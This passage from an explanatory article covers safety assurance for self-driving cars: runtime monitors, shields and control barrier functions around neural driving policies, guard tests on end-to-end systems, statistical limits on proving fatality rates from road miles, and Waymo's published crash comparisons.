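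The backup controller may also be hard to verify. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace an advance proof of the backup. In one case study, groups of F-16 aircraft with neural network controllers provably avoided collisions within the group, even though the controllers sometimes produced unsafe commands.

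### Allowing only safe actions

Full braking is unnecessary when the car only needs to stop accelerating. If the policy chooses between braking, holding speed and accelerating, a shield can forbid acceleration at 42.5 metres and still allow the other two. The shield that Prebet and colleagues derived from their proved highway rule worked this way.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues calculate a shield in advance by treating driving as a game. The environment moves, the car responds, and the car loses if it ever reaches an unsafe state. They find every state from which the car can ensure it never loses, whatever the environment does. The shield then permits only actions that keep the car in those states. It can give the learner a list of permitted actions before each choice, or correct a forbidden choice afterwards.

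The effort needed to build a shield depends on the specification and a simplified model of the surroundings, not on the size of the network. But the model has to include everything the real surroundings can do. If it leaves out a way for a cyclist to move, the shield may permit an action that leads to a crash.

### Correcting a command as little as possible

Acceleration and steering vary continuously, so a monitor can also adjust a command instead of replacing it. Control barrier functions provide a way to calculate the adjustment. Let h be a number that is zero or positive when the car is in a safe state. For a car at distance d from the point it must not pass, with speed v and guaranteed braking b, a suitable choice is

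$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b},$$

which is the distance that would be left over after an emergency stop. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, call h a control barrier function if every state has an available command that satisfies

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha(h),$$

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = kh, with k a positive constant. The spare distance may then shrink quickly while it is large, but not at all once it reaches zero. A car that starts with h ≥ 0 and always satisfies the inequality therefore never passes the point.

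In the braking example, dh/dt = −v(1 + u/b), where u is the car's acceleration and is negative when it brakes. The inequality becomes an upper limit on u:

$$u \le b\left(\frac{kh}{v}-1\right).$$

If a car is travelling at 20 m/s, with b = 5 m/s² and k = 1 per second, it may hold its speed at 60 metres but not accelerate. At 50 metres it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, and at 40 metres it must brake fully. With k = 4, it may hold its speed until 45 metres, and the required braking rises to the maximum between 45 and 40 metres. With a larger k, the monitor interferes less but brakes more abruptly.

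If the policy's command is within the limit, the car carries it out. Otherwise the monitor substitutes the closest permitted command. When the command covers both steering and speed, finding the closest permitted one is a small optimisation problem, which computers on walking robots and scale cars have solved 200 to 1,000 times a second. The theorem assumes that the command can change continuously, so a car that updates it only ten times a second needs some extra margin.

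The function h must account for how hard the car can brake. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) starts with the rule that a car must stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the vehicle ahead. At 20 m/s, that is 36 metres. If the vehicle ahead is stationary, obeying the rule from that distance would require braking at about 11 m/s², more than most cars can manage. In simulation, the paper's first controller kept the required gap but exceeded typical comfort limits on acceleration. The paper then adds the braking limit to h, which makes the set of safe states smaller.

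*Correctness Guarantees for the Composition of Lane Keeping and Adaptive Cruise Control* (Xu, Grizzle and colleagues, 2016) extended the method to steering and speed together. Its guarantee holds even if the original controllers are black boxes.

### What the proof covers

All three designs support the same kind of theorem. If the car starts in a state from which the fallback works, it will obey the specification forever, whatever the policy proposes. As in the earlier braking proof, every decision leaves the car able to stop in time. The policy's weights do not appear in the proof, so the policy can have billions of them. Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers do not need to repeat the verification when they change the policy.

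The theorem applies only if the monitor receives the car's true state, the fallback is always available, and the road and other road users behave as the environment model allows. The monitor also has to run correctly and on time. Sha requires proof that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt or delay the simple software.

The guarantee covers only what is in the specification. For example, a car that never leaves its parking space satisfies "never hit the car ahead", even though it makes no trip. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that earlier driving monitors mostly check for collisions, road departures and impossible manoeuvres, not whether the car can still complete its trip.

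Monitors can work very well where these conditions hold. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a tight turn, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system only has to avoid the ground, which stays still and is on its stored map, and it does so with one standard manoeuvre. A car in a city also has to avoid hazards that move and are not on a map, and no single manoeuvre works for all of them.

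### An undetected pedestrian

Suppose a pedestrian is standing 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. Braking at 6 m/s², the car could stop in 16 metres. But if the perception software misses the pedestrian, the monitor receives data showing an empty road and allows the policy to keep driving. The car then hits the pedestrian even though the monitor and its proof contain no errors.

The risk is greatest when the monitor and the policy rely on the same perception network, because one perception error then makes both fail. A separate sensor helps if it fails in different circumstances. Engineers can also make the monitor respond to weaker evidence of an obstacle, but then it will brake more often for shadows and plastic bags.

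### Stopping on a motorway

Hobbs and colleagues give stopping in a safe location as an example of a fallback for ground vehicles, but the middle lane of a motorway is not a safe location. A driver who approaches a stopped car at 30 m/s, reacts after one second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 105 metres to stop, and may not be able to see that far at night or over the crest of a hill. The stopped car still satisfies the specification "never hit anything ahead", which doesn't cover traffic from behind.

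A safer fallback would be to reach the hard shoulder, but some roads have no shoulder, and the car needs a gap in each lane it must cross. To guarantee this fallback, the monitor would have to keep a route to the shoulder open throughout the drive. The proof would also have to cover steering and the behaviour of drivers behind, which makes this fallback much more complicated than braking.

### Wrong assumptions and needless braking

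A monitor may intervene too late if its model of the environment is wrong, for example when a wet road reduces braking or another driver exceeds the limits assumed in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

Engineers can always assume wet-road braking, but the monitor would then intervene earlier than necessary on dry roads. In city traffic, it would spend much of the time overriding a policy that was driving safely.

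The developers of the F-16 system ranked "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions" because of this problem. They asked pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, they decided that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained to begin the manoeuvre. One pilot said that a single false alarm would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. A robotaxi has no pilot to do that, but its operator might loosen the monitor's limits if the car kept blocking traffic.

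### A guard for an end-to-end driving system

Guan and colleagues list runtime safety assurance among the open challenges for end-to-end driving. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, August 2026) tests a guard on one end-to-end system, TFv6, which uses cameras, lidar and radar. Adding the guard did not require retraining the network.

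The guard's five rules prevent the car from hitting an obstacle on its planned path, speeding, running a red light, failing to yield to a pedestrian, or steering too sharply for its speed. Each rule limits either throttle and brake or steering, and the guard outputs the permitted command closest to the network's.

A monitor that checks a fixed box in front of the car brakes needlessly for parked cars and for oncoming traffic on bends, so the guard considers only obstacles within a corridor around the network's planned path. It finds them from camera detections and, separately, from radar, which can detect solid objects that the network doesn't recognise. In one test, the network drove towards a painted wall as if it were open road, and the guard intervened.

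For a red light at distance d, the guard calculates the highest speed from which the car could stop in time, √(2ad), where a is the assumed braking. With 20 metres available and braking of 5 m/s², this is about 14 m/s. The guard then limits the throttle and brake command in proportion to the difference between this speed and the car's actual speed. When the two speeds are equal, the guard forbids acceleration but allows the car to coast, whereas a control barrier function would require full braking. With this guard, the car may still stop in time if its brakes are stronger than assumed, but the formula does not guarantee it.

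The test used Fail2Drive, a set of short simulated routes with rare hazards. Each of 100 hazards appears once with familiar objects and once with unfamiliar ones, and the car drove every route three times.

| Measure | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Routes completed cleanly, familiar scenes | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Routes completed cleanly, unfamiliar scenes | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Driving score, familiar scenes | 90.2 | 86.7 |
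| Driving score, unfamiliar scenes | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Routes with a pedestrian collision | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Routes with a collision with a fixed object | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Routes with a vehicle collision | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Routes with an infraction for driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The guard roughly halved collisions with pedestrians and fixed objects. The drop in vehicle collisions was about four runs in 300, which could be chance. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues took the unguarded figures from a public leaderboard and ran only the guarded version themselves, so small differences may also come from the set-up.

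These gains came with a rise in timeouts of 5 to 8 percentage points, and the driving score barely changed on unfamiliar scenes because it penalises a stalled car as well as a crash. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues argue that benchmarks should treat a cautious stop and a collision as different kinds of outcome. That is reasonable for a car waiting at a crossing, but less so for one that has stopped in live traffic. In another test, the network planned a path into the oncoming lane, and the guard stopped the car because it found no permitted command. The simulator recorded a timeout, but on a real road the stopped car might obstruct other road users.

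Patiño Idarraga and colleagues measured this improvement but did not prove that the guarded car avoids collisions. They call the corrections safe by construction as long as perception reports the hazard correctly, but the car still hit pedestrians on 3 per cent of routes.

### Choosing the safest of several plans

*DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, May 2026) combines changes in training with a check while driving. It starts from DiffusionDrive, a network that plans the next four seconds of movement, and adds training penalties for leaving the road, coming too close to others and moving jerkily. While driving, the system generates variations on the network's preferred path by changing speed or direction by 5 per cent or shifting the path sideways by less than a metre. It adds the network's second and third choices, scores all of them against a map and the predicted movements of other road users,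 and selects the safest.

On NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives, Sural and Rajkumar counted a plan as a catastrophic failure if it caused a collision, left the road or went in the wrong direction. Such failures fell from 653 (5.4 per cent) to 340 (2.8 per cent) out of 12,146 cases. Most of the drop was in plans that left the road, which fell from 448 to 154. The benchmark's collision score hardly changed, rising from 98.2 to 98.3 out of 100.

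This result is also measured rather than proved. The safest of several plans may still be dangerous, and the system has no proved fallback for when they all are. It needs to know the car's position to within a fraction of a lane's width and relies on predictions of what other road users will do. Sural and Rajkumar have yet to test it on a real car.

### Waymo's validation layer

Companies that run driverless cars also use separate checks. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) says the company's cars have a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" that verifies the trajectories its generative model produces. Here, verifying means checking each planned path, not proving mathematically that the car will be safe.

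Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end networks introduces risks, and that even the best models "still hallucinate". Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, since newer rivals hope to catch up by using such networks. A validation layer can catch a hallucinated path only if its own information about the road is correct, and how often it is correct has to be measured.

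## Statistical confidence: what miles on the road can show

Missed pedestrians, weak brakes and reckless drivers can all defeat a runtime monitor, and engineers can only learn how often by measuring. A fleet's crash record on public roads reflects all of these together, because it includes crashes of every cause. But serious crashes are so rare that a fleet has to drive a very long way before its record means much. Waymo's cars have driven far enough to show that they are in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities, but not far enough to establish how often they are in fatal ones.

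### Driving without a failure

Suppose a fleet has R failures per mile on average, and each mile carries the same small risk. The chance that it drives n miles without a failure is then e^(−Rn). To claim with confidence C that the true rate is below R, engineers need a failure-free run so long that a fleet with rate R would have managed it with a probability of only 1 − C. Setting e^(−Rn) equal to 1 − C gives

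$$n = \frac{-\ln(1-C)}{R}.$$

For 95 per cent confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, so the fleet must drive without a failure for three times the average distance between failures at rate R.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this to road deaths. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the fleet needs 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. At 99 per cent confidence the distance rises to 422 million miles, and at 50 per cent, a level that carmakers sometimes use for components, it falls to 64 million. Injuries are more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough.

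A single death during the trial raises the required distance from 275 million miles to 435 million. One death in 275 million miles is only weak evidence that a fleet is safer than human drivers, because a fleet exactly as dangerous as they are has a 20 per cent chance of causing no more than one death over that distance. With two deaths the requirement is 578 million miles, and with three it is 711 million.

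### Why a small improvement takes billions of miles

These distances apply to a fleet that is much safer than human drivers and so has few or no deaths. A fleet that is only slightly safer will have many deaths, and engineers will have to tell two similar death rates apart.

Suppose the fleet's true rate is 20 per cent below the human one. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the fleet about 43. The fleet's count would typically vary by six or seven either way by chance, so a gap of 11 is only just large enough to reach 95 per cent confidence. Even then the trial has only an even chance of success, because in half of all such trials the fleet would have more than 43 deaths. For an 80 per cent chance of success, Kalra and Paddock calculate more than 11 billion miles, using

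$$n=\lambda\left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{H-\lambda}\right)^2,$$

where H is the human rate, λ is the fleet's rate, and the two numbers correspond to 95 per cent confidence and an 80 per cent chance of success. As the rates approach each other, the denominator shrinks and the distance grows without limit. An improvement of 5 per cent would take 215 billion miles.

The formula relies on an approximation that works for large numbers of deaths. For a fleet with a fifth of human drivers' death rate, an exact calculation gives about 580 million miles. Large improvements therefore take far fewer miles to demonstrate than small ones.

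These figures are all calculated as if the human rate were known exactly. Kalra and Paddock point out that it isn't, because many crashes are never reported to police and the rate changes over time. In 1994 it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles. A self-driving car that is safer than the human drivers of one decade may not be safer than those of the next, who have better cars.

### The older argument about aircraft software

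Safety engineers made this argument about aircraft software in two papers more than twenty years before the RAND report. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) was disappointed that the report cites neither paper.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA published one of them in 1993. Aviation authorities commonly require catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion hours of flight. By the formula above, showing this for one copy of a program would take 3 billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli also rejected the popular shortcut of running several independently written programs and combining their outputs by vote. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, simultaneous failures should be extremely rare. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult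 parts of a problem, and confirming independence takes about as much testing as measuring the combined system directly.

In the same year Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini described the problem in terms of prediction. Suppose an assessor knows nothing about a program's failure rate in advance and treats all rates as equally plausible. After n hours without a failure, the probability that it will run for another m hours without one is

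$$\frac{n}{n+m}.$$

When m equals n, this probability is one half. On this evidence alone, a fleet that has driven 275 million miles without a death therefore has an even chance of driving the next 275 million without one. A good driving record supports predictions about a similar future distance, but not about one a thousand times longer.

Cars have an easier target than aircraft. Assuming an average speed of 25 miles per hour, human driving results in about one death every 3.7 million hours, a rate about 270 times aviation's limit. A large commercial fleet can drive that many hours in a year or two, but by then it is already carrying the public.

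### Counting evidence from before the trial

Littlewood and Strigini's assessor starts with no knowledge of the car, but engineers have usually done years of design reviews and tests before a car drives alone. With Bayesian statistics, an assessor can express this evidence as a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and update those probabilities as the fleet drives. But nobody can defend a complete set of probabilities for rates as low as one in 100 million miles, and a slightly optimistic prior can make the car look much safer than it is.

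Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the assessor, who makes only one limited statement, such as "I am 90 per cent sure that the death rate is no more than a tenth of the rate for human drivers". The calculation uses the most pessimistic prior that fits this statement. Xingyu Zhao, Lorenzo Strigini and colleagues applied the method to driverless cars in 2019, in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*.

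Let p be the human rate, ε the target of a tenth of it, and θ the assessor's initial confidence of 90 per cent. The most pessimistic prior puts θ at exactly ε, the worst rate that still meets the target. It puts the remaining 10 per cent just above p, where the car is too dangerous but only barely, so that a trial is least likely to expose it. After n miles without a death, the confidence C that the rate is no higher than p satisfies

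$$\frac{C}{1-C}=\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\,e^{(p-\varepsilon)n}.$$

Reaching 95 per cent confidence then takes 76 million miles instead of 275 million. An assessor who is only 50 per cent sure at the start needs 300 million, and one who is 10 per cent sure needs 524 million. The method saves miles only for an assessor who already has good reasons for confidence from outside the road trial. A proof about a runtime monitor could be one such reason, provided the assessor allows for the chance that the proof's assumptions are wrong.

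The method also has difficulty if someone dies during the trial. The most pessimistic prior would then place the assessor's 90 per cent confidence on a rate of exactly zero. The death rules out that rate, so all the initial confidence would disappear. Zhao and colleagues therefore have the assessor also state the lowest rate that any real car could achieve.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their report, Google's test fleet, which later became Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's crash comparison covers ordinary streets but not freeways, and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

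Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95 per cent (94.8 per cent before rounding). Human drivers would therefore have had about 58 such crashes, and Waymo had 3. The same arithmetic gives the other counts in the table. The intervals treat Waymo's crashes as a Poisson count, the usual model for rare independent events, and treat the human figure as exact.

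| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

A count of 3 gives a 95 per cent interval of 0.6 to 8.8 for the long-run average. Even at the upper end, Waymo would have 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than the benchmark. The company also describes this as "twenty times fewer", which is the middle of a range from about 7 to about 90 times fewer.

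Waymo also uses the exact Poisson method for its crash-rate intervals. For the percentage reduction, it uses a variant called Clopper-Pearson, which also allows for chance in the number of human crashes. The two methods should nearly agree here, because the human data cover billions of miles, and Waymo's calculations show that the interval hardly changes once they cover more than 100 million.

Both methods account only for chance, so the interval would be just as narrow if the human benchmark were twice as high as it should be. Waymo raises the benchmark for injury crashes because police never record an estimated 32 per cent of them. Without this correction, the estimate for human drivers would be about 700 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and the reduction would fall from 82 per cent to 74.

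In September 2026 Waymo announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. The phrase "at least" covers crashes that hurt several people, but it doesn't account for chance. Even if the benchmark is exactly right, the Poisson interval means the number of injury crashes avoided could be from about 810 to 870.

The reductions also differ by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96 per cent below the expected number (15 against 404), while rear-end crashes were only 48 per cent below it (88 against 169). A car can do little to avoid being hit from behind. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed reports of all 45 Waymo crashes between mid-February and mid-August 2025 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 24 of them another vehicle hit a stationary Waymo, and in 7 another vehicle ran into the back of a moving one. Software faults arguably played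 a part in only a handful. One of Waymo's clearest failures was mechanical, when a front wheel came off a car in Austin.

### How little the record settles about deaths

Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. It counts three crashes with a serious injury or worse. That count includes any fatal crashes for which it has the police report, so at most three of the counted crashes were fatal. At least one person has died in a crash with a Waymo. According to Understanding AI, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo in Tempe, Arizona, in 2025, and another car then hit the motorcycle.

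At the rate in the RAND report, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 271 million miles. If Waymo has had one fatal crash, the 95 per cent interval for its rate is 0.01 to 2.1 per 100 million miles. If it has had three, the interval is 0.2 to 3.2. Both intervals include the human rate of 1.09, so although the data show a large reduction in serious injuries, Waymo's fatal-crash rate could be anywhere from far below the human rate to about twice as high.

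The death rate for human drivers is also hard to establish. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self driving cars* gives 1.35 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022. It also cites Carnegie Mellon engineer Philip Koopman's estimate that unimpaired drivers go about 200 million miles between deaths. The first rate implies 3.7 deaths over Waymo's distance, and the second implies 1.4.

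National and fleet rates also count crashes differently. A national rate per mile counts a fatal crash between two cars once, while a fleet's record includes every fatal crash that any of its cars was in. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100. The fair benchmark for a fleet is therefore somewhat higher than the national crash rate, and using it favours Waymo.

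With one fatal crash so far, Waymo would need a total of 435 million miles to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is below 1.09, and with three it would need 711 million. It therefore needs another 160 to 440 million miles, if it has no more fatal crashes. Yoshida and Koopman likewise write in *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success* that the industry is still "hundreds of millions of miles" from knowing whether robotaxis save lives. Driving that far is no longer impossible, since Waymo had driven 96 million miles by June 2025 and drove about 175 million more in the following year.

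The calculation is the same whoever was to blame for the Tempe crash. Koopman warns in *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes* that people say "no fatal crashes" when they mean none for which the robotaxi was at fault. Waymo's published comparison avoids this mistake by including every crash in which another road user or object made contact with one of its cars in traffic.

A large drop in serious injuries makes a drop in deaths likely, since many of the same crashes can cause either. Waymo also says that its cars do not speed or drive drunk. In a simulated reconstruction of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This evidence gives good reason to expect fewer deaths, but it does not measure the death rate.

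### Software that keeps changing

The mileage formula assumes that one unchanging system drove all the miles. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects that every software update could invalidate the experience gathered before it, and updates may come as often as weekly. An update that fixes ten problems can introduce a new one that would not appear in the old version's record.

Waymo replies that pooling is normal in this kind of research. Studies of automatic emergency braking combine several manufacturers' systems to find the technology's overall effect. Splitting the miles by version would leave too few for each, and recent versions account for most of the total because the fleet has grown fast. Almost two thirds of the miles were driven in the year to June 2026.

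Waymo's fleet averaged about 15 million miles a month that year, which determines how much can be shown about any one version. Human drivers would have had about 55 injury crashes over that distance, so a version that had them as often as human drivers would stand out within a month. Human drivers would have had only about three serious-injury crashes, so a version would need a month without any to support the claim that it is better than human drivers on that measure. To support the same claim about deaths, it would have to run unchanged for a year and a half without a fatal crash.

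The pooled record is better evidence about the company than about any one version. If dozens of successive releases have performed well, Waymo's process for approving releases probably works, and the next release will probably be good too. Waymo makes this argument, and says it decides whether each version is safe enough using separate checks before release, not past crash rates. This is a reasonable use of the record, but the case for a new version's safety still depends on those checks until that version has driven enough miles to be judged on its own record.

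### Which human drivers to compare with

Human crash rates vary greatly by location. Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo calculates these benchmarks from police records in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, most of them Waymo researchers, published the method in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, in a comparison covering Waymo's first 56.7 million miles.

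Waymo's adjustment cannot correct for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. This matters because crashes are more frequent late at night. But no plausible weighting of districts would remove the whole difference. Waymo's highest rate, 0.86 injury crashes per million miles in Los Angeles, is less than half the human rate in Phoenix, the lowest of the five benchmarks.

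In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman questions whether the average driver is the right comparison. The average includes drunk drivers, inexperienced teenagers and people driving cars more than twenty years old with few safety features, whereas a robotaxi is new and well maintained. Its advantage over a sober adult in a recent car must therefore be smaller than its advantage over the average driver.

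Waymo answers that comparing its cars with the average driver shows how its service changes the roads as they are now. It also points to a study with the insurer Swiss Re that used a stricter benchmark, drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of these newer cars. For property damage the figures were 88 and 86 per cent. Newer cars therefore explain little of the gap. The study does not isolate sober drivers, and Waymo says that nobody has good data on how many miles they drive.

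Professional drivers may be the most relevant comparison for a taxi service. In 2026 a report claimed that robotaxis would cause more deaths and serious injuries in New York than the taxis and ride-hailing cars they replaced. Andrew Miller (2026), who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, rejects the claim. According to Waymo, there is no public data on taxi and ride-hailing drivers' crashes and mileage that would allow an independent check. The transport researcher David Zipper, quoted in Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem*, argues that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver.

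Researchers outside the company have found a smaller but still large difference. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over roughly 50 million miles, a reduction of 68 per cent, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) suggests that Austin was an exception. The 68 per cent figure does not contradict Waymo's 82 per cent, because studies count different kinds of crash. The evidence is strong that Waymo has fewer injury crashes than the general driving population, but Zipper's doubt is fair for deaths and for comparisons with the best human drivers.

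### Remote staff and empty cars

Waymo's cars can contact a person for help in confusing situations. Yoshida and Koopman argue that companies play down how much these people contribute to safety. Gizmodo's *Maybe We Should Pump the Brakes* notes that companies publish little about when remote staff step in. The nearest public figure comes from California, where Waymo reported that its automated system disengaged, or stopped driving, once every 9,793 miles. Waymo told Gizmodo that this is not a useful measure because it includes new test vehicles and unfamiliar conditions.

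The crash statistics measure the whole service, including its staff, so they don't distinguish problems the car solved from those a person solved. That distinction matters to anyone who wants to use the record as evidence about the driving policy alone, or to predict what happens when the fleet grows faster than the staff. Yoshida and Koopman report that when a power cut left many robotaxis needing help at once, there was not enough remote help and cars were stranded across a city.

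Robotaxis also drive some of their miles empty, on the way to a passenger or a charger. An empty car has nobody inside to injure, so these miles lower the injury rate per mile without showing that the car drives more safely. Waymo replies that its count includes injuries to people outside the car, and that airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board. Crashes that set off an airbag and crashes that caused an injury both fell by 82 per cent, so empty cars can't account for much of the reduction. Injury crashes with pedestrians, who can be hurt whether or not the car is empty, fell by 93 per cent.

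Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes that a robotaxi causes without touching anyone, such as when it stops suddenly and two cars behind it swerve into each other. It has to leave them out because police records of human crashes also omit vehicles that made no contact. But if robotaxis stop unexpectedly more often than people do, the omission favours them. Koopman lists this kind of risk, passed on to other road users, among the things that a vehicle's own crash rate can miss.

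### New cities and concentrated risks

The 271 million miles come from five metropolitan areas, none of which gets much snow. By the summer of 2026, Waymo had also opened its service to anyone in Houston and Dallas, and was preparing to drive without a specialist in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. It was also testing a new vehicle model and planned to start in London and Munich. A rate from Phoenix is some evidence about Las Vegas, where the streets and weather are similar, but much weaker evidence about a snowy morning in Denver.

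Even within the five areas, local evidence can be thin. Over 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, Waymo had no serious-injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about two. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would also have had none about 15 per cent of the time. For injury crashes of all kinds, Waymo had about 7 in Atlanta against an expected 56, a difference far larger than chance can explain. In a new city, a few million miles can therefore be enough to confirm a difference in common crashes, but confirming one in serious crashes takes much longer.

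Harm can also be concentrated in one group even when the average rate is low. Koopman imagines that automated cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that every victim is a child on a crosswalk, hit by a car that ran a red light. The public would still reject the cars. He calls such patterns risk hot spots and wants limits on them in addition to a low overall rate. Waymo's figures show no such shift towards people outside cars, since injury crashes with cyclists fell by 86 per cent and with motorcyclists by 82 per cent. But the figures count only crashes, so they leave out cases where a car drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

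### What other operators disclose

Koopman considers Waymo's claims overstated and says that, even if true, they do not apply to other companies. Every operator of automated cars in the United States must report its crashes to the regulator NHTSA. Waymo also voluntarily publishes its miles for each area, a list linking each crash to the regulator's records, and the data behind its benchmarks, so that outsiders can repeat the calculation.

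Tesla discloses much less. It has confirmed about 380,000 driverless miles in the year after it launched its robotaxi service, and unlike the rest of the industry it hides the details of the incidents it reports, according to the personal blog dshr (2026). Human drivers in Waymo's areas would have had, on average, between one and two injury crashes over that distance and fewer than 0.1 serious ones, so even a crash-free record would be almost no evidence that Tesla's system is safer. By the mileage formula, Tesla would need about 800,000 miles without an injury crash to show that it has a lower injury-crash rate than those drivers, and the public would need the incident details to check the count.

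### Why bounds from learning theory do not help

Machine-learning researchers have theorems about how a trained network will perform on new data. If these gave tight limits for driving, companies could replace some road miles with mathematics.

One well-known theorem covers networks that learn by imitating an expert driver. Suppose the network disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the situations the expert meets, and a drive consists of T decisions, each of which is good (cost 0) or bad (cost 1). Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that

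$$J(\text{network}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\varepsilon,$$

where J is the expected number of bad decisions in a drive. The square comes from the closed loop. At each of the T decisions, the network has a chance of at most about ε of making its first mistake. After that the car may be in situations missing from the training data, so the theorem has to assume that every later decision is bad too. T chances of a first mistake, each followed by up to T bad decisions, give T²ε.

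On a drive of 1,000 decisions, which lasts 100 seconds at ten decisions a second, a network that disagrees with the expert once in a thousand decisions has a T²ε of 1,000. The theorem then guarantees that the network makes at most 1,000 more bad decisions than the expert. Because the drive has only 1,000 decisions, this bound would hold for any network, and such a bound is called vacuous. A more careful count halves it to about 500, which would still allow the car to drive badly for half the trip. To bring T²ε below one bad decision, ε would have to be under one in a million for this drive and under one in 1.3 billion for an hour's drive.

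In 2011 Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell described DAgger, a method that slows this growth. The network drives during training, the expert says what to do in the situations that result, and the answers are added to the training data. If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, the bound grows in proportion to T instead of T², which in the example reduces it from 1,000 to a small number. But no expert can undo hitting someone, and even one bad decision in 100 seconds is far too many if it causes a collision like that.

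Engineers would also have to establish ε, and the mileage formula applies here too. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the network disagrees with the expert less than once in a million situations, they would have to test it in 3 million independent situations without a disagreement. Successive camera images are far from independent, so they would need many more than 3 million images.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

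Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, offers a more useful guarantee. It adds an error margin to the output of any network, however large, and limits how often the true value will fall outside that margin. Suppose a network predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second. Engineers collect 999 past cases, measure how far each prediction was from the actual position, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. If the 990th error is 1.2 metres, they draw a circle with that radius around each new prediction. The next pedestrian has at least a 99 per cent chance of being inside the circle.

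If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 99% chance of being among the 990 smallest. This proof holds regardless of how the network works. A planner that keeps the car out of the circles then has a stated probability of avoiding the pedestrian at that moment. This is close to a perception contract, except that the engineers calculate the margin from data instead of assuming it.

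The 99 per cent is an average over all pedestrians. If one pedestrian in a hundred is a child who runs, the guarantee holds even when the circle misses every running child, provided it contains everyone else. Engineers can calibrate a separate margin for running children, but that requires enough recorded cases, which ordinary driving rarely supplies.

The new case must also come from the same source as the old ones. A circle computed from summer data in Phoenix has no guarantee for icy pavements in Denver. The car itself can break this condition, because pedestrians react to it. If the planner uses the circles to drive closer to people than the cars that recorded the data did, people will move differently, and the old errors will no longer be representative of the new ones.

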